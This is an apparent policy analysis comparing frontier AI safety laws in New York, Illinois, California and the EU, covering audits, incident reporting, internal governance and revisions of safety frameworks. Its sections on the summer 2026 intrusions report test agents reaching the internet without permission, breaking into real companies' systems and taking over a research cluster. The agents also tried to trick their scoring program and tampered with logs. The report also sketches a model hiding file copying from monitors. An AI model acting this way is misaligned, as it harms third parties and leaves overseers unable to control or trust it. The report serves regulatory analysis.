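New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required large developers to undergo an annual audit, starting when the act took effect or 90 days after a developer first qualified as large. The auditor would have had access to unredacted materials, and the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted report. The final act omits the audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

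The New York bill would also have required developers to state the requirements in their safety protocols specifically enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them (§1420(12)(e)). This would have made audits more useful, because an auditor can check whether a developer ran three named tests before each release much more easily than whether it tested "as appropriate".

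### What Illinois requires

Illinois revived the idea in May 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, the Daily Herald reported.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's ten items, including the word "approaches". The duties to have a framework and an annual audit both start on 1 January 2028. A company that later becomes a large frontier developer gets 90 days before its audit duty begins.

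The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

These rules may be looser than the Code's test of independence. Suppose an accounting firm audits a developer for $2 million a year and also sells it $40 million of consulting. The firm could claim to have no "financial interest" in the developer because it owns no shares, but the consulting income might make it financially dependent under the Code's definition. The auditor's report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, but the act does not expressly limit consulting work.

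The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the act, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

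METR calls this a procedural audit because the act never directs the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. That description is mostly right, but section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section must therefore consider whether the developer's claims match its evidence, which requires some judgement about the substance of those claims.

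The developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to post a summary and a redacted version online. It must also send the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act gives these officials no clear right to the unredacted report, but it exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some.

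The earlier example of a chief executive who releases a model despite the safety committee's findings shows the limits of the audit. For a release in February 2028, the auditor should report a deviation only if the framework forbade it. The auditor should also object if the company misled the public about its safeguards, whatever the framework said.

The finding may also come late, because the act requires an annual audit but sets no deadline for completing it. The public might not learn of the February release until 2029.

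Illinois audits could still help enforce the other states' laws. Most developers will probably use one framework for all three states. If an Illinois auditor reports that a company didn't follow its framework, California's attorney general will have evidence of a violation. He has no routine way to get such evidence under California law.

### The case for mandatory audits

The argument for requiring audits everywhere depends on three premises:

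1. Developers' own reports are not reliable enough.
2. Outsiders with access can find what those reports miss.
3. Enough qualified and independent auditors exist, or will exist by the time the duty starts.

#### Are developers' reports unreliable?

A company that reports on itself has an obvious reason to be generous, and SB 53 has no routine check on what it reports, a gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation has criticized. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that a company and its critics can disagree about whether the company followed its framework, with no neutral party able to settle the matter, though it does not show that developers routinely lie.

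The state laws already punish false statements, but an attorney general has to suspect a statement before investigating it. The ban also does nothing about honest mistakes, such as when a team forgets one of the tests it promised and believes it ran them all. Audits would catch some of these mistakes, so they would be useful even if every developer were sincere.

#### Can outsiders find the problems?

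Outside parties can often assess whether a laboratory complied with its framework. Records show whether a committee met before a launch, who attended and whether the laboratory ran the tests it promised. This is ordinary audit work and doesn't require a complete science of AI safety.

The premise is much weaker if the aim is to learn whether a model is dangerous. Seth and Sankarapu's objection to behavioural tests also applies to tests run by outsiders, because a model that hides an ability from its developer may hide it from them too. Outside testers can bring new methods and may have less incentive to reach a favourable result, but they usually know the model less well than its developer does.

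A compliance audit is only as strict as the framework it checks. Illinois did not adopt the rule in New York's first bill that a third party must be able to tell whether the developer had kept its commitments. A developer with a vague framework will find it easier to pass, which gives lawyers another reason to remove specific commitments. The public may also mistake a clean audit for proof that the company's models are safe. An auditor could reduce both problems by listing the commitments that were too vague to check. The Illinois act allows this because the report may recommend improvements to the developer's policies.

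#### Are there enough auditors?

Lawmakers have disagreed about how soon to require audits. New York's first bill was written as if auditors were available immediately, California's committee wanted to wait until 2030, and Illinois chose 2028. The Code also allows for a shortage, at least of model testers, by making an exception when a search for them fails.

The shortage is probably less serious for compliance audits than for model testing. Accounting firms already know how to examine records and internal controls, and Illinois lets them hire people with the technical knowledge they lack. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires much rarer skills and secure facilities. A legal duty would also create demand, whereas a voluntary system gives firms little reason to train staff for work that developers may never buy.

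Auditors' independence may be harder to secure than their competence. If ten companies are large enough to need an audit, there are only ten audits a year. A specialist firm with three of those clients cannot easily afford to lose one, and in Illinois the developer chooses its auditor and can switch the following year. A regulator could select the auditors instead and recover the cost from developers. New York already charges large frontier developers for the running costs of its new office, so a similar levy could pay for audits if the legislature authorised them.

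Overall, the case for requiring compliance audits is stronger than the case for relying on them for safety. California and New York require developers to follow their own frameworks but lack a regular check that they do, which mandatory audits would provide. Ziosi and colleagues want something broader, saying that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and that many governments will want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety testing before they allow its deployment. An Illinois audit cannot provide that confidence, because a developer can pass it without letting any outsider test a model. The mandatory independent testing that Governor Newsom recommended would come closer to providing it.

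## Safety incidents

An annual audit comes too late to deal with an incident such as a model breaking into another company's servers during a test. All three regimes require a developer's framework to describe how the developer finds and handles incidents, and they separately require the developer to report each qualifying incident to the authorities.

Item 8 of SB 53 requires a framework to cover "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" (§22757.12(a)(8), in AGORA's copy). New York has the same item in §1421(1)(h), in the New York State Senate's text. Separate sections (§22757.13(c) in California and §1422(3) in New York) require every frontier developer, including those too small to need a framework, to report incidents. A large developer therefore breaks the law if its framework ignores incidents or if it reports them late, even if it meets the other requirement.

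### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident in §22757.11(d), and New York copied the list into §1420(4):

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes "death or bodily injury".
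4. A frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. For stolen weights and loss of control, an injury to one person, such as a broken wrist, is enough. Harm from a catastrophic risk must meet the much higher threshold in the state definition.

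Under the injury requirement, a developer does not have to report the theft of a leading model's weights as a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt, even if a foreign intelligence service copied them. By then, the developer may have no way of knowing that its model was involved.

Only the deception clause, (d)(4), applies without any injury or damage. It could cover a model that falsifies its activity logs during ordinary coding work to hide from staff that it is copying files. The clause excludes the same conduct in a test designed to elicit it. It also seems to exclude a model that openly switches off its monitoring, because that involves no deception.

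### Serious incidents and near misses in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
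- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Measure 9.3 of the Code (Samwald et al.), reportable harm can be to one person and includes serious harm to mental health. A signatory may therefore have to report a single user's psychosis, which neither California's law nor New York's would cover.

Measure 9.3 also sets a deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights. Article 3(49) does not mention such breaches, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A signatory could therefore argue that a breach is a serious incident only if it also causes one of the outcomes in the Act, though the separate deadline for breaches would then have little purpose.

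The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". For example, a filter might fail and let a model give instructions for making a pathogen to a user who turns out to be a biologist and reports the fault. A near miss alone doesn't require a report, but signatories must take near misses into account when they identify risks (Measure 2.1). If a near miss suggests that a signatory's risks are unacceptable, the signatory may have to reassess its Framework (Measure 1.3). A report of a serious incident must include any related pattern of near misses that the signatory has detected (Measure 9.2).

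Signatories must also collect information before anything goes wrong because, according to recital (j), the relevant information is often dispersed and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to review sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and downstream companies to report problems, and keep the resulting records for at least five years.

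The Code's glossary classifies incident reporting as a "governance mitigation", so the Framework's high-level description of mitigations should include it, even though Measure 1.1 does not list incidents among the Framework's contents.

The state laws have no comparable duty to collect information. A developer that never reads its test logs may never discover an incident, so its reporting deadline may never start. Item 8 partly corrects this because a framework must describe how the developer identifies incidents, but a Californian developer could write that it investigates only when someone complains.

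### Reporting deadlines

| Regime and event | Deadline | Starts when |
|---|---|---|
| California: any critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York: any critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Both states: an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger |
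| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU: death | 10 days | Same |
| EU: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same |

Under New York's rule, a company cannot gain time by delaying a formal decision. If its engineers have convincing evidence of an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday and its lawyers confirm it on Friday, the report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday. The engineers' knowledge would normally count as the company's if handling such evidence was part of their job, even if the company argued that it had not itself "learned" what they knew. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on Friday, because SB 53 does not define discovery.

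The 24-hour rule applies only when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk", so an incident must already have occurred. If thieves steal a model's weights and threaten to use them in an attack next week, the rule does not apply, because nobody has been hurt and the theft is not yet a critical safety incident. It would apply if an earlier attack with the same weights had already injured someone. Reports under this rule go to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

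Reports to California and New York give the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A signatory's first report to the AI Office must also cover the chain of events, the victims and the company's response. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution.

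### The intrusions of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In both cases, the models ran without the full safeguards of the public versions.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. From 10 July, agents broke into Hugging Face and obtained credentials and some private data. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

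Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests, according to KQED. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff identified the link on 20 July, and the company announced its role on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) later updated that announcement to add that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services.

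Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company started the search on 23 July, identified three intrusions by the next day and notified those affected on 27 July. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

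In July, Anthropic described the first three intrusions as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In August, it found a fourth, which dated from January. In a fuller assessment in September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real.

### Did SB 53 cover them?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in because it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. On the known facts, he was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident. Neither company reported a death or injury, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. OpenAI's agents evaded its control, but the loss-of-control clause applies only if someone is hurt.

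The deception clause is harder to rule out for OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI models, independently investigated the agents' behaviour and found that agents had tried to trick the test's scoring program and tamper with logs (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The attorney general could argue that this was deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, and that the exception for evaluations does not apply because OpenAI had built the test to measure hacking rather than deception of its own staff. As evidence of catastrophic risk, he could quote OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot".

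OpenAI could reasonably argue that tricking a scoring program may not subvert "controls or monitoring", because the program measures success at a task. It could also reasonably argue that the agents' demonstrated ability to break into real systems does not prove a material increase in the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses.

Whether OpenAI had to report the incident is less clear than Snow's answer suggests. He spoke more than two weeks before reports from OpenAI and the outside investigators made the evidence of log tampering public. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the incident-reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. If the deception clause did apply and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its incident report was due on 4 August.

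Anthropic's intrusions fit the clause less well. The company found no attempt to conceal anything or evade oversight, but it found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the most troubling case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. Under the Code, "deception" includes behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not the model intends it. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", and a court would probably expect something closer to an attempt to mislead.

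New York's act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same four definitions, so these answers will stay the same. The only change will be that the report is due sooner.

Item 8 might have been more useful than the reporting rule, because OpenAI blames weak escalation of early warnings. The company has since clarified who must respond to an alert and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI put that rule in its frontier AI framework, California could penalise the company for not following it. But item 8 covers only critical safety incidents, so a framework can omit the procedure for lesser events, such as the unauthorised internet access in May.

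### Did the EU rules cover them?

The Code applies to the intrusions much more clearly, because a cyberattack on a real company is a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured. On that basis, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July, five days after it linked its models to the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's report on the intrusions it identified on 24 July was due by 29 July. These reports need not be public, so the companies may have submitted them privately.

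Both companies could rely on the AI Act's research exemption, at least for prototypes they never meant to sell. The exemption is a weaker defence for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are not research prototypes. The Code treats versions with fewer safeguards as versions of the same model, so a company cannot easily claim that the version it tested was a separate research model.

The Commission would also have to consider that both deadlines fell before 2 August, when it gained the power to enforce Article 55. However, a signatory must keep updating its report on an unresolved incident, and Anthropic found its fourth intrusion after the Commission gained that power.

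Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days, so the Code's deadlines would be a benchmark for judging whether a company had been too slow.

Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. During the institute's own test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. Measure 9.3 depends on the model's involvement rather than on who ran the test, so a developer may still have to report an incident that occurs during an outside tester's work.

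### Proposals to widen the law

Scott Wiener, who now considers his SB 53 too narrow, joined legislators from New York and Illinois on 4 September to urge AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

OpenAI had published its own proposal on 21 August. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. The rule would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

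SB 53's definition of an incident already covers unreleased models, and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The Hugging Face break-in fell outside three of the four categories because it caused too little harm, not because the models were unreleased. Extending the law to models in training and evaluation would therefore not be enough by itself. The more important part of OpenAI's proposal is the new category of conduct, which requires neither injury nor a billion-dollar loss.

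That category would cover the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's intrusions. It would not cover an agent that shut down a hospital's network without exposing confidential information. It also would not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, because the cluster did not belong to a third party, or humans stealing a model's weights, unless someone was hurt in the theft.

LawAI argues that reporting should be mandatory because governments need to learn from real events and companies may be reluctant to disclose their failures. The public learned of the July intrusions quickly because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose them, but a legal duty would matter most for a company that preferred not to.

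A reporting rule needs a severity threshold, because a broad duty could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. In its wider search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, but closer review found only the same four serious intrusions. Unauthorised entry into another company's systems is a workable threshold because it is easier to verify than a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe and does not require officials to wait until someone is hurt.

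A wider reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its intrusions only because it looked for them, months after some had happened. If every discovery starts a deadline and creates legal exposure, a less careful company may prefer not to search. The Code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to keep track of relevant information. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is also "not an admission of wrongdoing". SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records but offers no such assurance, so California would do better to combine a wider definition with a duty to monitor, as OpenAI proposes.

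OpenAI's request came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills in 2026. Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that lawmakers were still calling for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards in late October, after questioning AI executives at a hearing. Governor Newsom's November recommendations were also only proposals. A bill to carry out OpenAI's request would now have to go through the session that opens on 7 December. Ziosi and colleagues likewise list ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks.

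From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If Snow's interpretation stands, the first summary could omit the best-known AI incident of 2026.

States could also learn more by sharing the confidential reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes doing this through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's office can already share incident reports with other government bodies (§1422(5)).

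The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation could examine whether the research exemption covers a model that attacks a real company during a test.

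## Internal responsibility and revision of the framework

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's leaders did not know how significant an early warning was. A framework can prevent that kind of failure only if it makes someone responsible for acting on warnings. The people responsible can often rewrite the framework, so its value also depends on whether they follow a rule or weaken it when it becomes inconvenient.

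### Item 9 and the designated officer New York removed

Item 9 of SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" (§22757.12(a)(9), in AGORA's copy). It does not specify an office or committee, or require anyone to be independent of the teams that build the models. But a company that publishes safety principles without assigning anyone to apply them would not meet the requirement, because it would have no practice to "ensure implementation" of them.

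New York uses the same words in §1421(1)(i) but requires developers to describe their practices in detail, which should at least include who makes which decision.

The original RAISE Act required a developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance" (§1420(12)(e), in AGORA's copy). The rewritten act, in the New York State Senate's text, has no such requirement. Developers must give the state the names of three contact persons, but the main contact's job is to receive inquiries from government bodies (§1428(3)(d)), which a junior employee could do.

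Designating a senior person lets investigators know whom to question first, and makes it harder for executives to claim that each thought another was checking. But the original clause did not require that person to be independent, so a company could have designated its head of research.

### The four responsibilities in the Code

Measure 8.1 of the Code, in the text by Samwald and colleagues, requires a signatory to define four responsibilities and allocate them across the organisation, from the board down to operational teams. The allocation must suit the company's structure. The measure also describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

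| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it in the presumed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or head of product |
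| Support and monitoring | Supporting and monitoring the risk processes, including conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Advising the board on whether the processes are adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit function and outside assurance as appropriate |

Banks divide responsibility in a similar way. The lending department is responsible for its bad loans, a separate risk department monitors the lending, and auditors check both.

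A signatory that combines risk monitoring with research or product development can still comply with Measure 8.1, but it loses the presumption and would have to persuade the AI Office that its own arrangement is suitable. For small and medium-sized companies, one board member may have primary responsibility for oversight, and the presumption requires only that at least one executive is assigned support and monitoring.

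### A head of research who signs off risk assessments

At a hypothetical company, the head of research leads the team that built a new model and wants to release it in May. The same person also conducts and approves the risk assessment.

In California, the company can keep this arrangement. Its framework could state that "the head of research approves every risk assessment before release", which describes a governance practice. The attorney general might argue that a practice cannot "ensure implementation" if the person it is meant to restrain also runs it, but the act does not require separate roles. The company would risk a violation only if it called the assessment independent, which would probably be a misleading statement. If the framework promised independence, the company would also have broken its own framework.

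New York's law also lets the company keep the same person running the research and approving the assessment. However, a detailed description should reveal this, so outsiders could judge the conflict of interest themselves.

A signatory to the Code must describe in its Framework how it allocates responsibility (Measure 1.1, point 3). To keep the presumption, this company would have to give the risk assessments to another executive, create a board committee or similar body for oversight, and assign someone to provide assurance. The Code separates assessing a risk from creating it, but the head of research could still own the risk. For instance, the chief risk officer might send an assessment to the board committee, while the head of research decides which safeguards to add and answers for the result.

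There is a good argument for leaving ownership with the head of research, who knows the models best. Research teams may also treat safety as somebody else's problem if a separate department is responsible for it. The argument for letting the head of research make the assessment is much weaker. A head of research who concludes that a model is too dangerous delays their own project, and may not notice how much this affects their judgement of an unclear test result.

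A risk officer who is separate from the research team but lacks staff or information can only approve what the researchers provide. Measure 8.2 therefore requires the board to oversee whether those responsible for risk get enough people, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because testing and research compete for the same machines. If the head of research controls the cluster and gives the testers 1% of it in the fortnight before a launch, the chief risk officer's independence does little to ensure adequate testing. The state laws do not mention resources.

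### Risk culture and whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that an executive signed an assessment nobody carried out. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give safety employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and violations (§1107.1(e) of the Labor Code). The developer must give an employee who makes a report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

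If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that a protected report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway for legitimate reasons. These rules protect only safety employees, so a product engineer who found the false assessment would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

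An earlier version of New York's bill, S6953-A, had wider whistleblower protection. It covered employees generally, as well as corporate officers and the contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. A company that retaliated could have owed the employee up to $10,000 per violation. The legislature removed the whistleblower section before it passed the bill in June 2025, so the section was already gone before the 2026 rewrite. The state's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, still covers New York employees.

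Measure 8.3 of the Code requires signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture". Its examples include leaders who explain the Framework to staff, employees who can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys that find staff comfortable raising concerns. Another is not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. These are only indicators, so a signatory does not breach the Code by skipping the survey. Retaliation is more serious because Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

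### Reviewing the framework

California and New York both require a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate" (§22757.12(b)(1) in California, §1421(2)(a) in New York). Neither law specifies what the review must examine. A company could comply with a brief review, change nothing and publish nothing. New York's original act required the review to account for changes in the models' capabilities and in industry best practices.

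The Code requires each signatory to assess its Framework every 12 months after a model goes on the market (Measure 1.3). It must determine whether the Framework is adequate for its models, including for how it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. It must also determine whether it has followed the Framework, list any departures and their causes, and plan remedies if there is a risk of further departures.

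An assessment is due sooner if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework, or will do so. The Code's examples include a planned change in how the signatory develops models, safeguards that have become less effective, and serious incidents or near misses that suggest the risks from its models are unacceptable. The incident may involve another company's model if the two models are similar. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, other signatories running similar agents in similar test environments arguably had to reassess their own Frameworks.

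Measure 1.4 requires signatories to give the AI Office every update of their Framework, but it does not mention the assessment. If an assessment finds departures from the Framework and the signatory leaves the Framework unchanged, the AI Office may not learn of them unless it asks for the records that signatories must keep under Measure 10.1.

### When a changed model needs a new report

In California and New York, a developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. Neither law defines the phrase, but item 6 requires the framework to describe how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial.

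A company might define a modification as substantial if it adds more than 20% to the model's training compute. Suppose it then gives an existing model a set of hacking tools and ten times as much computing power to work on each problem, with no further training. Under that definition, no new report is due. The attorney general could answer that "substantially modified" is a statutory term, which a developer's framework cannot redefine. The company would reply that the model itself has not changed, only the equipment around it. That reading is plausible, even though the change could make the model far more dangerous.

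The Code requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Measure 7.6 lists "access to additional tools" and an increase in inference compute, the computing power a model uses to produce answers, among the changes that can do this. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately and plans to release it, the signatory must finish a full assessment before the release.

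A signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk.

### Deleting a rule before a release

A hypothetical company promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test the filters of any model above the framework's biological threshold before release. In June 2027 the company has such a model ready, but the laboratory cannot start until August. The board deletes the promise on 10 June, and the company releases the model on 14 June.

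#### California and New York

The deletion is probably lawful in California. SB 53 does not forbid a developer to weaken its framework, and no official has to approve the change. If the deletion is a material modification, the developer must publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days (§22757.12(b)(2)), in this case by 10 July, almost four weeks after the release.

The act sets no standard for the justification. A statement such as "We no longer consider outside testing necessary" might be enough, though giving a false reason could violate the ban on misleading statements. The order of events matters more, because if the company had released the model on 9 June and deleted the promise the next day, it would have broken the framework then in force.

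The 30-day period is also less useful to the company than it seems. If the old framework is still on its website on 14 June, the public will read a promise the company has already abandoned. The attorney general could call this a misleading statement about how the company implements its framework, and an executive who voted for the deletion could hardly claim good faith. The attorney general could also argue that the company must follow the published version until it publishes a new one. The company would answer that the law expressly allows 30 days for publication, and that a framework consists of "documented" protocols, not published ones. Publishing the change before the release would avoid both disputes.

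The transparency report is due by 14 June in any case and must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. A careful reader could therefore notice that the laboratory test is missing before seeing the new framework.

A developer can use its framework to restrict its own freedom to make such changes, although a cautious lawyer will leave such a restriction out. Item 6 requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "revisiting and updating" it. If the framework requires 60 days' notice for every change, a deletion made on four days' notice violates it.

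New York's rules on material modifications are the same, so the company could also make the change there. Its framework would have to describe the amendment procedure in detail, so it would be harder to leave out who can change the rules and on what grounds. The rewritten act is stricter than the original in requiring developers to justify material modifications as well as publish them. However, the original also banned unreasonably risky releases, and that ban would have applied whatever the company deleted from its framework.

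#### The Code

Deleting the promise would not help a signatory much, because the Code itself requires independent external testing, with two exceptions.

A signatory has more freedom over rules that it wrote for itself. Suppose it raises the score that defines its biological tier from 60% to 70% because its new model scored 64%. It must record in a changelog how and why it changed the Framework, with a version number and date, and give the AI Office the new text within five business days. If the change is confirmed on Thursday 10 June, the deadline is 17 June, three days after the release.

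The signatory must also justify why the new tier still ensures that the risk is acceptable, and the updated Framework must remain state-of-the-art. New evidence that models scoring 64% give novices no real help might justify the change, but a competitor's launch date would not.

The AI Office could also argue that the change came too late. Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to confirm its Framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. If that deadline also applies to updates, a Framework confirmed on 10 June cannot support a release before 24 June, by which time the AI Office will have had the new text for a week. The signatory could reply that the deadline appears in the measure on creating a Framework, and that the separate measure on updates sets no such deadline. The text supports the signatory's reading slightly better, but the AI Office's reading would do more to prevent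 last-minute changes.

### Anthropic's revisions

The closest documented cases come from Anthropic, which has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since 2023. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed ASL-3, the security standard for its more dangerous models. The standard already did not require defences against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new version extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Anthropic executive had told TIME that the model was better than its predecessors at advising novices on producing biological weapons.

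Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" on its page of policy updates. The company argues in its changelog that the biological danger comes from large numbers of users getting past the filters, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This is a real justification that would probably have satisfied SB 53, had it been law at the time. But the timing raises the suspicion that the company could not meet the old standard by launch day, and its published explanation does not settle whether it could.

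The larger change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, confirms that the earlier policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place. Version 3.0 replaced this unconditional promise with company plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

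Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (8 July 2026) retains this structure. It commits the company to delay development and deployment when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, or when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. In a close race with rivals that lack strong safety measures, the company has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause.

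Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant deployment decisions, but it no longer gives the officer a fixed standard that a model must meet. The blogger Zvi's objection, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the new policy has "no pre-deployment gate mechanism" is therefore slightly too strong for this version, but right about what the company gave up.

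#### Did the change clear the way for a model?

According to the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect. Two weeks earlier, the company had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. If a model crossed that threshold, the old policy required the company to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment.

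These dates do not show that the old policy would have blocked Mythos. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model was below the threshold, and it was already writing sabotage risk reports for its strongest models that covered some of the same issues.

The forum post accuses Anthropic of breaking the new policy instead. Version 3.0 required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic published one on 7 April, but some partner companies had already been using Mythos for several weeks. The policy did not define public deployment, so Anthropic could argue that access for a few partners did not count. According to the post, a breach is likely on this point, but a second alleged breach, over internal use, is much less clear.

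#### Would SB 53 have required a justification?

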